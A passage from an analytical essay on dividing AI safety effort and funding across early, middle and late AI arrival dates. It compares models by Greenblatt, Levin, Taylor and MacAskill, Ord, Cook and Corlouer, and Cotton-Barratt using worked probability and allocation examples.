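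Early arrival is also riskier, in Greenblatt's view, and a riskier world usually has more risk that safety work can remove. Suppose the probabilities of early, middle and late arrival are 25%, 45% and 30%, and the chances of catastrophe in those worlds are 30%, 8% and 3%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 12%, and the early world contributes 7.5 percentage points of that, or more than 60% of the total. If a given amount of work removes the same fraction of the risk in each world, logarithmic returns imply that more than 60% of the effort should go to early arrival, even though its probability is only 25%.

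Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, calls this consideration "firefighting" and says it depends on how likely catastrophe is overall. If someone thinks that chance is quite low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, and the median date of catastrophe might be one by which AI has only a 20% chance of having arrived. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely whenever AI arrives, and it fails if early arrival is so dangerous that extra work could hardly help. Greenblatt also acknowledges that the point depends on how large the risk is and on which interventions work best.

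Greenblatt already gives early arrival a substantial probability. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, he put the chance by the end of 2028 a little below 30%, up from about 15%. AI systems had begun to finish software projects that would take a person months or years, provided that the results were easy to check. Greenblatt described these guesses as unstable.

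Whether such a forecast justifies putting most people on early arrival depends on how long the early period lasts. Suppose the period ends in 2028 and AI has a 30% chance of arriving within it. With logarithmic returns and no overlap between the work for different dates, early arrival should get more than half of the effort only if it is at least 2.3 times as tractable as later arrival. If the period instead covers the next five years and the probability is 50%, any advantage in tractability is enough. Greenblatt also favours work aimed at early arrival because it should carry over to later dates better than work aimed at later arrival carries over to early ones.

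Critics of a strong focus on early arrival accept several of these points. According to Wiblin, Ord agrees that early-arrival work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it covers the time when society is least prepared. Ord also thinks that governments give early arrival too little weight, but rejects advice to work only on projects that produce benefits within a year or two. Forethought calls neglect and the higher risk of AI takeover important considerations, but doubts that they settle which dates have the most leverage.

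Delaney lists reasons on both sides, finds those for prioritizing early arrival "a bit stronger", and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord examined, that date is around the start of 2029, about a year before the median. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic, since people should in theory weigh their impact across every date. A single percentile also can't show how to divide effort. Two planners could share a 30th percentile but disagree about how likely AI is to be decades away, and so about how much work later arrival deserves.

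### Turning leverage into shares

Levin calculates a division of effort across dates in *Timelines to what?*, published in June 2026 in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, Multiplier. Levin recommends thinking about when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Some will come before a milestone such as the full automation of AI research, and others will come afterwards, including decisions about how to use AI once the risk of extinction has passed. Levin calls each period's share of these decisions its decision importance.

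In a conversation, Greenblatt endorsed rough figures that place 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. The 15% is about half of Greenblatt's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Even if AI arrives early, many of the important decisions can come later.

Levin then multiplies each period's share by an estimate of how much difference work can make in that period. The multiplier is 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and ⅓ after 2036. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% when scaled to total 100%. The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest.

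Levin applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective, through 2036. For a planner who assumes that AI will arrive at the end of 2033, studying and working straight away are tied, because five years at 1.4 times the impact equal seven ordinary years. In a simple calculation that weights each period's work by its decision importance, the degree scores 63 and working straight away scores 60. With the multipliers, the degree scores 61 and working scores 87, because the student misses the two years that now matter most.

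Levin adapted the multipliers from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be totally wrong. Levin thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones.

A larger problem appears if a planner uses the adjusted percentages to divide a field's effort. Levin justifies the multipliers by both neglect and tractability, which imply different divisions. Under logarithmic returns, the best division is proportional to each period's importance times its tractability. If the multipliers measure only tractability, that division is 44/24/19/13. If they measure only neglect, every period is equally tractable, and the best division matches the original importance figures, 15/25/20/40.

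| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Levin's multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Best division if the multipliers are all tractability | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Best division if they are half tractability, half neglect | 28% | 27% | 21% | 25% |
| Best division if they are all neglect | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Effort already expected, if they are all neglect | 6% | 19% | 19% | 56% |

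The "half" row splits each multiplier into two equal factors, so that 3 becomes 1.7 for tractability times 1.7 for neglect. The last row shows how effort would have to be divided for neglect alone to produce Levin's multipliers, since a period with three times the leverage must then have a third of the effort. In that case, people should still shift effort to the period before 2029, but only until its share rises from 6% to 15%.

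The two readings differ even more when returns diminish more slowly. With a curvature exponent of 0.5, the best division gives each period effort in proportion to the square of its weight, so the period before 2029 should get 63% of the effort if the multipliers reflect only tractability and 8% if they reflect only neglect.

Levin suspects that the AI safety field's present effort is close to the 44/24/19/13 division. If so, and if the multipliers mostly reflect neglect, the case for that division depends on people outside the field and those who join it later doing most of the work for the period after 2036. If they won't, the field may already have too many people working on the years before 2029.

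## The case for giving later arrival more

Arguments for focusing on early arrival mostly compare how much risk a year of work can remove at each date. But the value of removing risk depends on how good the future it protects would be, and that future may be better if AI comes later. Later arrival also leaves time for projects that need years before they do any good.

### What a saved future is worth

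In a Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare how much leverage work has if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is.

Let *P* be the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover and *K* the value of the future if it does. If a future after a takeover is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*. Raising *P* by a small amount Δ*P* adds Δ*P* × *K*, which Taylor and MacAskill call takeover impact. Raising *K* by Δ*K*, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, adds *P* × Δ*K*, which they call trajectory impact. People who argue for early arrival often compare only Δ*P*.

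To estimate *K*, the two assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, and they multiply the chances of getting past four obstacles. Each chance is conditional on there being no takeover and on humanity having got past the obstacles above it in the table.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
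| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection, or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (*K*)** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

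MacAskill's totals are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because MacAskill is much more doubtful that people with good enough values will hold power. But the comparison between dates depends only on the ratio between each person's totals, and both put 2035 first. Taylor's ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.21, or 1.29, so work aimed at 2027 has to remove 1.29 percentage points of takeover risk to be worth as much as work aimed at 2035 that removes one point. For MacAskill, it has to remove 1.54 points.

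By Taylor's figures, work aimed at 2045 would have to remove 93% more risk than work aimed at 2035, and by MacAskill's, 58% more. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, and using 0.16 would lower the 93% to about 75%.

Taylor's reasoning about power helps to explain why the middle date does best. It depends on which country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of this if AI arrives in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks a tiny group would then take control about half the time. The United States' chance falls from 85% to 55% to 35% over the same dates. The risk of a coup there, if it gains the advantage, also falls, from 22% to 10% to 7%, because later arrival probably means slower progress and more time for institutions to react. The combined risk of extreme concentration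 of power is 24% in 2027, 20% in 2035 and 27% in 2045.

This obstacle accounts for only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2035. Most of the gap comes from the rows on values and reflection, which hold the least certain numbers in the table. Taylor calls them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the last row. If each author had given 2027 the same figures as 2035 in those two rows, the 2035 advantage would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill.

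Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily favor the short timeline. Taylor and MacAskill initially expected later arrival to look better because early arrival seems so chaotic, and they had not fully appreciated how much China's growing chances would count against later arrival. They think including *K* in the comparison matters more than their numbers.

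### What it does to the best mix

In the allocation model, *K* is the value at stake, so it multiplies the weight of each world. In the earlier example, early, middle and late arrival have probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, and chances of catastrophe of 30%, 8% and 3%. Suppose every catastrophe is an AI takeover, returns are logarithmic, and the same effort removes the same fraction of the risk at each date. The table gives the best division before and after counting *K*. Its last row covers work that improves the future instead of reducing takeover risk, if that work is equally tractable at every date.

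| Kind of work | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing takeover risk, ignoring *K* | 62.5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Reducing takeover risk, with Taylor's *K* | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| Reducing takeover risk, with MacAskill's *K* | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Improving the future if there is no takeover | 20% | 47% | 33% |

Counting *K* moves a few people in a hundred from early to middle. That can't outweigh a tenfold difference in risk between early and late arrival, but it could change the answer when the risks are closer. In the earlier example, where early arrival had a weight of 0.50 and middle arrival 0.45, either author's figures would put the middle world ahead.

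Work on improving the future should focus more on later arrival because it is wasted if AI takes over, and Forethought expects takeover to be less likely if AI arrives later. The effect is fairly weak in this example, where the chance of avoiding takeover is 97% with late arrival and 70% with early arrival, a ratio of only 1.4. If the risk of takeover with early arrival were 80%, the ratio would be almost five.

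A stronger case would require Δ*K* to be larger at later dates too, and Taylor and MacAskill are unsure that it is. Another decade or two would help people understand the problems, since researchers have analysed some of them, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years. But the AI safety community now has close links with the leading companies, and it would lose much of that influence if governments took over AI projects or China took the lead. Early arrival could even be safer, because today's AI systems learn a great deal about human values from human text, and a later design might not.

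Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, called this the counterargument he had most sympathy with. It assumes that a large share of all work should go to improving the future and that such work has more leverage if AI comes later. He accepts neither premise, but is very uncertain about both. The first matters a good deal because, on Taylor's figures, a field that split its people equally between the two kinds of work would put 39% of them on early arrival, not 59%.

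### People now and money later

Taylor and MacAskill give different advice to individuals and to funders, even when both want to prevent a takeover. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once will remove enough extra risk to justify preparing for early arrival. They think funders should plan for AI arriving closer to 2035.

If AI arrives in 2027, the field will run short of skilled people before it runs short of money. Funders will struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars when nobody has time to start organisations or train researchers. Later arrival allows time for both. It may also bring a long period when funders can pay for controllable AI workers of roughly human ability. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can hire as many equally skilled copies as it can afford.

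Hurried spending buys less, which in the model changes the shape of the early world's returns curve as well as its weight. Suppose a funder has $10 billion, and the first dollar does 50% more good in the early world than in the middle one, after allowing for probability. If the marginal return in each world falls to half its initial value after $10 billion and to a third after $20 billion, the best split is $8 billion for the early world and $2 billion for the middle. If the early return instead halves after only $1 billion, the best split is $1.7 billion for the early world and $8.3 billion for the middle, even though the first dollar still does more good in the early world.

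Later arrival also gives resources time to grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six, although the movement could also lose its money or its purpose. This is a weaker reason to favour later arrival than it looks, because with logarithmic returns, tripling a donation doesn't increase its impact if total spending has also tripled. The same cancellation drives Cotton-Barratt's second model. Donors gain impact by waiting only if their resources grow faster than everyone else's, and governments may be spending heavily on the problem by then.

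### Projects that take years to pay off

*Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) argues for giving later arrival more effort on grounds that don't depend on how good the future will be. Work such as founding an organisation, finishing a PhD or climbing the ranks of a government does little good for years and may then do a great deal. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book on the largest risks to humanity, Ord thought there was no time to write another. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including a year or more after publication. But Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

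Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI. People's best option is often several times better than their second best. In the interview Wiblin published, Ord conceded that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, but argued that 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for the loss.

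However, the 20% discount doesn't include what a quick project would have done if AI came early, when work may have several times the leverage. Someone who chooses the slow project gives that up too. Ord acknowledges that the neglect of AI safety today sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

Suppose a quick project pays off whenever AI arrives, but does *L* times as much good if AI arrives early, before a slow project can pay off, as it does if AI arrives late. If the chance of early arrival is *q*, the slow project does more good in expectation only if, when AI arrives late, it does more than 1 + *L* × *q*/(1 − *q*) times as much good as the quick one.

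| Chance that AI arrives first | Multiple needed with equal leverage | Multiple needed if early work has three times the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |
| 90% | 10 | 28 |

If early and late arrival are equally likely, a project with ten times the impact is worth starting whether or not early work has extra leverage. If early arrival is 80% likely, the project is worth starting only if early work has little extra leverage.

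It is harder to tell how often a slow project does that much good. Ord's main example is Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to people in the poorest countries. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact of donating alone. But Ord picked this example knowing that it had worked. If a founder has a one in 50 chance of a thousandfold gain, the expected multiple is 20, which is enough to pass most of the tests in the table. If the chance is one in 500, the expected multiple is 2, which is enough to pass only a few. Ord recommends such projects only for the right people and opportunities.

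Some slow research may be useful even if AI arrives before anyone finishes it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI researchers could pick up an unfinished line of work and continue it. One reader objected that AI companies would spend most of their computing power on their own research, so someone would first have to persuade their leaders.

Time can also make a problem easier to solve. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union proved they were reducing their bomber fleets by sawing aircraft in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suspects that many people who say nobody could verify a US–China agreement on AI have spent less than a day thinking about it. If AI takes longer, mass unemployment could also make slowing AI down popular with voters.

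These are reasons to think AI safety is more tractable if AI arrives late, though not necessarily for people working today, whose plans may be out of date by then.

### Whether specialists already lean too far

Ord accepts that early arrival deserves somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, and wants governments, academics and civil society to shift their efforts toward it. But Ord thinks the people who already specialise in AI risk may have shifted too far.

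In January 2026, *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) asked users of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, for suggestions. Ord proposed that the movement gives too little weight to later arrival, and called its hedge against early arrival "more of a full-on bet". Ord added that even if people have the right median date, they do too little for the half of cases that fall after it. By March, *Broad Timelines* described this neglect of later arrival only as a risk, since it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Ord's evidence was that calls for work on very early arrival are much more common than calls for work on late arrival.

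Calls for work don't reliably show what work people do. A post on the same forum, *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, lists several underfunded activities that may do more good than research if AI comes soon, such as showing decision-makers dangerous AI abilities and running peaceful public campaigns.

Levin guesses that about 44% of present effort goes to the period before 2029, although the comparison with arrival forecasts is rough because Levin's periods sort decisions, not arrival dates. With logarithmic returns, 44% is the right share if the early world's weight is 0.79 times that of all later worlds together. Ord forecasts about a 10% chance that AI arrives by 2029, so early work would have to be seven times as tractable, or protect a future seven times as valuable, to justify that share. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord examined puts the chance at 28%, and early work would then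 need only a twofold advantage. Ord's suspicion therefore rests largely on Ord's own forecast, and Kokotajlo has since moved to an earlier one.

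## The case for concentrating when returns rise before they fall

The arguments so far assume that each extra person-year adds less than the one before, but some safety work may not start that way. A treaty that only one of two rivals has signed restrains nobody, and if inspectors can see only half of a country's data centres, the country can cheat in the other half. If preparing for an arrival date takes many pieces like these, returns follow an S-shaped curve. The first years of work achieve almost nothing, and each further piece then adds a lot, until little is left to fix.

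Diminishing returns make a neglected world attractive because the first units of work there do the most good. But if returns are S-shaped, the first units are among the least useful, so a field that spreads a small budget across several worlds may do too little in each to accomplish much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who considers catastrophe from AI very likely, gave a reason to expect a threshold in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. One character works for a company that builds drones that handle money. The other, a security expert, thinks that hiring a security adviser won't help, because the person in charge needs a rare talent for security. Without such a person, having to hurry might cut a project's chance of being secure tenfold, "from 0.0% to 0.0%". A reader who had worked in fraud prevention doubted the comparison, since banks do well enough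 with imperfect precautions, losing a small sum to fraud each year. Partial precautions are worth having against many small losses but may be worth very little against a single failure that nobody can undo.

### Two worlds with the same threshold

Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and that in each world the chance of a good outcome follows the same logistic curve, a standard S-shape:

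chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*x* − 50)/10))

Here *x* is the effort aimed at that world. Success and failure are equally likely at 50 units, and the 10 sets how gradually the chance of success rises. The first ten units raise it by about one percentage point, from 0.7% to 1.8%. The ten units between 50 and 60 raise it by 23 points.

| Total effort | Chance of success with an even split | Chance of success with everything in one world |
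|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 12% | 37% |
| 100 units | 50% | 50% |
| 140 units | 88% | 50% |

With 60 units, an even split gives each world 30, and success is 12% likely whenever AI arrives. Putting all 60 into one world raises the chance there to 73% and leaves the other at 0.7%, for an average of 37%. With 140 units, an even split takes both worlds past the steep part of the curve, and concentrating would waste effort on a world where success is already nearly certain.

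At exactly 100 units, every division gives 50%, because any gain in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other. Below 100, the field does best by putting all its effort into one world, and above 100 it does best with an even split.

The equal-returns rule breaks down here. An even split of 60 units satisfies the rule, since one more unit would add the same amount in either world, but it is the worst division available. Moving ten units from one world to the other would raise the chance in one by 15 points and lower it in the other by only 7. Assigning each unit in turn to the world where it adds the most can also fail. A planner with 140 units would put the first 100 into one world, because until then another unit there adds more than a first unit in the other. The remaining 40 would go to the other world, giving an overall chance of 63%, compared with 88% from an even split.

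Conservationists face the same problem when they move animals to found new populations, because a group that is too small will probably die out. *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management* shows that equal shares are a local minimum if every site would get too few animals to pass the steepest point of the curve. Below a certain total, all the animals should go to one site.

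*Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026), a paper about dividing practice time among skills, gives a general rule for options with identical returns curves. The planner finds the amount of effort at which an option yields the most per unit, brings as many options as possible to that amount, and gives the rest nothing. The rule is exact when the budget is a whole multiple of that amount. For the logistic curve above, the amount is about 68 units. With four equally likely worlds and 140 units, the field should therefore give 70 units to each of two worlds. Its overall chance of success would be 44%, compared with 18% for an even split among all four and 25% for putting everything into one.

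If returns are all-or-nothing, the planner has to choose which worlds to prepare for and which to ignore. Rao shows that this is the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Suppose early, middle and late arrival have probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, and preparing for them takes 40, 70 and 60 units of effort respectively. A field with 100 units should prepare for early and late arrival, for a 55% chance of success, even though middle arrival is the most likely. With 110 units, it should prepare for early and middle arrival instead, for a 70% chance.

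### Working where success is within reach

The slope of the logistic curve is *S* × (1 − *S*) ÷ 10, where *S* is the current chance of success. The slope is greatest when *S* is 50%, so an extra unit of work helps most when the outcome is most uncertain. The slope is the same at 5% as at 95%.

Delaney sees this as a reason to prepare for later arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should expect that if humanity survives, AI probably arrived late. It may therefore be better to invest in worlds where AI arrives late, since the chances of survival are better there. This reverses the firefighting argument, which favours preparing for early arrival because most of the risk is there.

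In the table below, two planners agree on the probability of each arrival date but disagree about how dangerous AI is. The gains are in percentage points of overall success, weighted by each world's probability.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Optimist's chance of success | 70% | 92% | 97% |
| Optimist's gain from the next unit | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
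| Pessimist's chance of success | 3% | 30% | 60% |
| Pessimist's gain from the next unit | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The optimist should put the next unit into the early world. The pessimist gains thirteen times as much by putting it into the middle world instead. By these figures, the early world needs about 35 more units to reach even odds, while the middle world needs only about 8. A field with many more than 35 units to spare could make the early world worth the effort even for the pessimist, so the pessimist's conclusion depends on the budget as well as on the danger.

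Delaney calls this consideration "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish) uses the example of a losing player of *Magic: The Gathering* who works out which cards could still win the game and plans for one of them to turn up, however unlikely. Ladish was writing about AI risk in general, in reply to Yudkowsky's advice to maximise the log odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. Within one world, that is the same as maximising the chance of survival, but adding up log odds across worlds would mislead a planner. In the two-world example with 60 units, every division gives the same total log odds, although the chance of success ranges from 12% to 37%.

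Planning for favourable worlds can become wishful thinking. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the drone company's employee can't see how to win if the expert is right, and proposes assuming the expert is wrong. The expert replies that someone might do this once in a lifetime, but people who do it repeatedly end up planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. Four independent assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being true have less than a 1% chance of all being true. Ladish also warns against relying on one clever scheme, and thinks people without a real way to win should spend their time looking for one.

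Late arrival is a safer assumption than most because forecasters estimate its probability, and a planner can multiply a plan's value by that estimate. A planner who also assumes that governments will agree to a pause and that AI will turn out easy to align has to multiply by those probabilities too.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, made the fullest attempt to combine an S-shaped curve with a spread of arrival dates. They asked how quickly funders should spend before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.

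In their model, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research covers safety knowledge and skilled people, and influence covers personal connections and the ability to get policies passed. Both lose value over time, and influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Returns to spending diminish steeply within any single year.

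Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is a logistic function of preparedness in that year. The funder wants the spending schedule that maximises the sum, over all years, of

probability that AGI arrives that year × chance of success that year × discount factor

The 2% annual discount allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. The funder never chooses between projects suited to different arrival dates, but spending quickly amounts to a bet on early arrival and saving to a bet on late arrival.

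Cook and Corlouer varied the median arrival date and the difficulty of the problem. The table gives the approximate best spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's money per year, and how much better the best schedule performs than spending 2% on research and 2% on influence every year.

| Difficulty | Best rate, 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median | Improvement, 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
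|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% | 12.3% | 5.85% | 1.55% |

They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% a year, when actual spending was at most 3%. Some of their figures are inconsistent. In one passage, the rate for the hard problem with a 2050 median is 6.5%. The improvement over a projection of actual spending is 15–50% in the summary and 18–40% in the introduction. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, it is around 30% in the discussion but 14.9% in the table.

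The S-curve has its clearest effect when the problem is hard. The funder should spend faster on a hard problem than on any easier one if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower if it is likely by 2040 or 2050. Cook and Corlouer explain that a funder who can reach the steep part of the curve should spend heavily to get there, while one stuck on the flat part should spend steadily. If the problem is hard and the median AGI date is 2050, the best schedule barely improves on constant spending.

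A funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save for late arrival. Saving makes sense when success is unlikely now but would become much more likely once preparedness reaches a level the funder can achieve within a few decades. The discount rate also has to be low, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little. One example combines a median AGI arrival date of 2030, a hard problem and a discount rate of 0.5%.

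Spending heavily now despite expecting AGI late makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is fading or quickly becoming more expensive. One example assumes a median AGI arrival date of 2050 and medium difficulty. A high discount rate also favours spending early.

Another table in the essay shows how the result changes with the starting budget. The score is the funder's chance of success, reduced by the discount.

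| Starting money | Score | Points gained per extra $1 billion since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.044 | n/a |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 13 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 8 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 5 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 3.5 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.8 |

Returns to money diminish at every step, even though success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. This is probably because returns to each year's spending fall so quickly and the funder already has some research and influence to build on. So an S-curve at the last stage of a process does not by itself justify concentrating. However, these figures come from a single set of inputs and concern the funder's total money, not the amount aimed at one date.

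The conclusions also depend on what the funder values. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another single-funder model, in which nobody knows how much research will be enough. The best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year if AGI's median arrival date is around 2050, and at 5% if AGI is a decade away. The funder in this model also values any money left after AGI arrives. An earlier version without that assumption led to much faster spending, and under some conditions the funder would have spent everything.

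### How far to trust the spending rates

Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their model was its treatment of other people's research, especially if AGI is far off. They also assumed that the funder's work can't delay AGI, that safety research and AI progress don't affect each other, and that returns to spending diminish at the same rate every year. The model has about 40 inputs, many of them guesses, and the solver may miss the best spending schedule. When they drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, near the bottom of the headline range.

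One reader thought the approach largely right but found mistakes serious enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is imminent, depended on the unit of money. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending. The reader also pointed out that a funder who controls only part of the money needs a different kind of model, because that funder is in a strategic game with other funders.

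The $4 billion figure was out of date less than three weeks after the essay appeared, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Cook and Corlouer had assumed that about 15% of effective altruism's money would go to AI risk, and more than half of that money was the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In the essay's table, halving the starting money lowers the score by 31%.

### What a better forecast is worth

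Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate what a funder loses by planning for the wrong date. Cook found the best schedule for each of two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one from Metaculus with a median of 2039, then scored both schedules under both forecasts. A second model replaced money with capacity, meaning people, skills and trust, which a community can build up or use for work that helps at once but soon loses its value.

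| Model | Forecast assumed true | Score with the other forecast's schedule | Score with the right schedule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 2027 median | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | 2039 median | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | 2027 median | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | 2039 median | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

These figures are from the body of the essay. The summary gives 40% for a funder who moves from near-certainty in the later forecast to near-certainty in the earlier one, and 20% for the reverse. These two figures appear to be swapped.

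In the detailed figures, wrongly planning for early arrival leads to larger losses than wrongly planning for late arrival, presumably because a funder can't recover money already spent or the growth it would have earned. Cook found the largest losses when the problem is hard and the funder is mistakenly confident that AGI will come soon. But actual spending was below the best rate even for the later forecast, so a call for faster spending made sense under either forecast.

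A funder whose credence in the earlier forecast shifted by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing by changing the schedule, particularly if they had started near an even split.

In the two-world example, by contrast, a field with 60 units and equally likely worlds should put everything into one of them. If its credence in that world then drops from 50% to 45%, switching to the other raises its chance of success from 33% to 41%. Cook's funder faces no such jump, partly because the research they pay for counts whenever AGI arrives. This funder has little reason to argue about moderate disagreements over dates, but a field that had to pass a separate threshold for each date would have good reason to.

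Both sets of results are guesses from 2022, and the forecasts are also out of date. Cook's earlier forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2025. The Metaculus median behind the later forecast has since moved forward to 2033. Neither essay seems to have a direct follow-up.

The closest recent work, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), covers an 18-month period of very fast AI progress and takes the start of that period as given. An AI company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Gan finds that the company should give safety research more computing power relative to customers early in the period, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the remaining danger. In the baseline, a plan of this kind that takes computing power from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from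 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge scales the danger down and doesn't have to reach a threshold to help. Even so, safety work does the most good when the outcome is uncertain. Both of Gan's cases roughly halve the total hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. That raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. If the chance of catastrophe started at 99%, halving the hazard would lower it only to 90%, a gain of 9 points.

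## How fast returns diminish

Thresholds favour concentrating effort only if the planner has some idea where the threshold lies. In the earlier two-world example, it lay at exactly 50 units of effort, but nobody can give such a number for making advanced AI safe. Once a planner accounts for this uncertainty, the S-curve flattens into something close to a logarithm.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

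Cotton-Barratt starts with the simplest kind of threshold, where a problem has a fixed difficulty *D* and the field gets nothing until it has spent *D* units of effort, which solves the problem. People can estimate the difficulty of giving every child a laptop fairly well, but they can't estimate the difficulty of writing down a full description of human values even to within a factor of ten.

Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 person-years. Spending 10 gives a one in six chance of solving it. Raising that to two in six takes another 10, and the remaining four sixths take a further 20, 40, 80 and 160. For any one difficulty, the chance of success jumps from zero to one once enough work is done, but averaged over all six, returns diminish steeply.

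The general formula assumes that *D* lies somewhere between *x* and *y* and is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between them. Then:

chance of success by effort *z* = log(*z*/*x*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*)

This is the fraction of the logarithmic scale from *x* to *y* that the effort has covered. If *x* is 10 person-years and *y* is 100,000, the chance is 25% after 100 person-years, 50% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. Each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points. After *z* person-years, the next one adds 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)), which is 0.11 percentage points at 100 person-years and 0.011 at 1,000. These are logarithmic returns, the limit that power curves approach as α falls to zero.

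The result also holds if the chance of success at each possible difficulty follows an S-curve instead of a step. Suppose success is impossible with less than half the typical effort required and certain with more than double the typical effort. A slight increase in a field's effort then helps only in cases where the typical effort is within a factor of two of the field's current effort. On a logarithmic scale, those cases make up the same share of the possibilities at any level of effort, so each doubling adds the same amount to the chance of success, except within a factor of two of *x* or *y*.

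In the two-world example, 60 units gave a 37% chance of success if the field concentrated them on one world and 12% if it split them evenly. Now suppose that success in each world requires reaching a threshold that could lie anywhere between 5 and 500 units. Splitting evenly then does better, with a 39% chance of success against 27% for concentrating. This range still assumes less uncertainty than Cotton-Barratt had in mind, since the suggested test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than about 30% of the probability.

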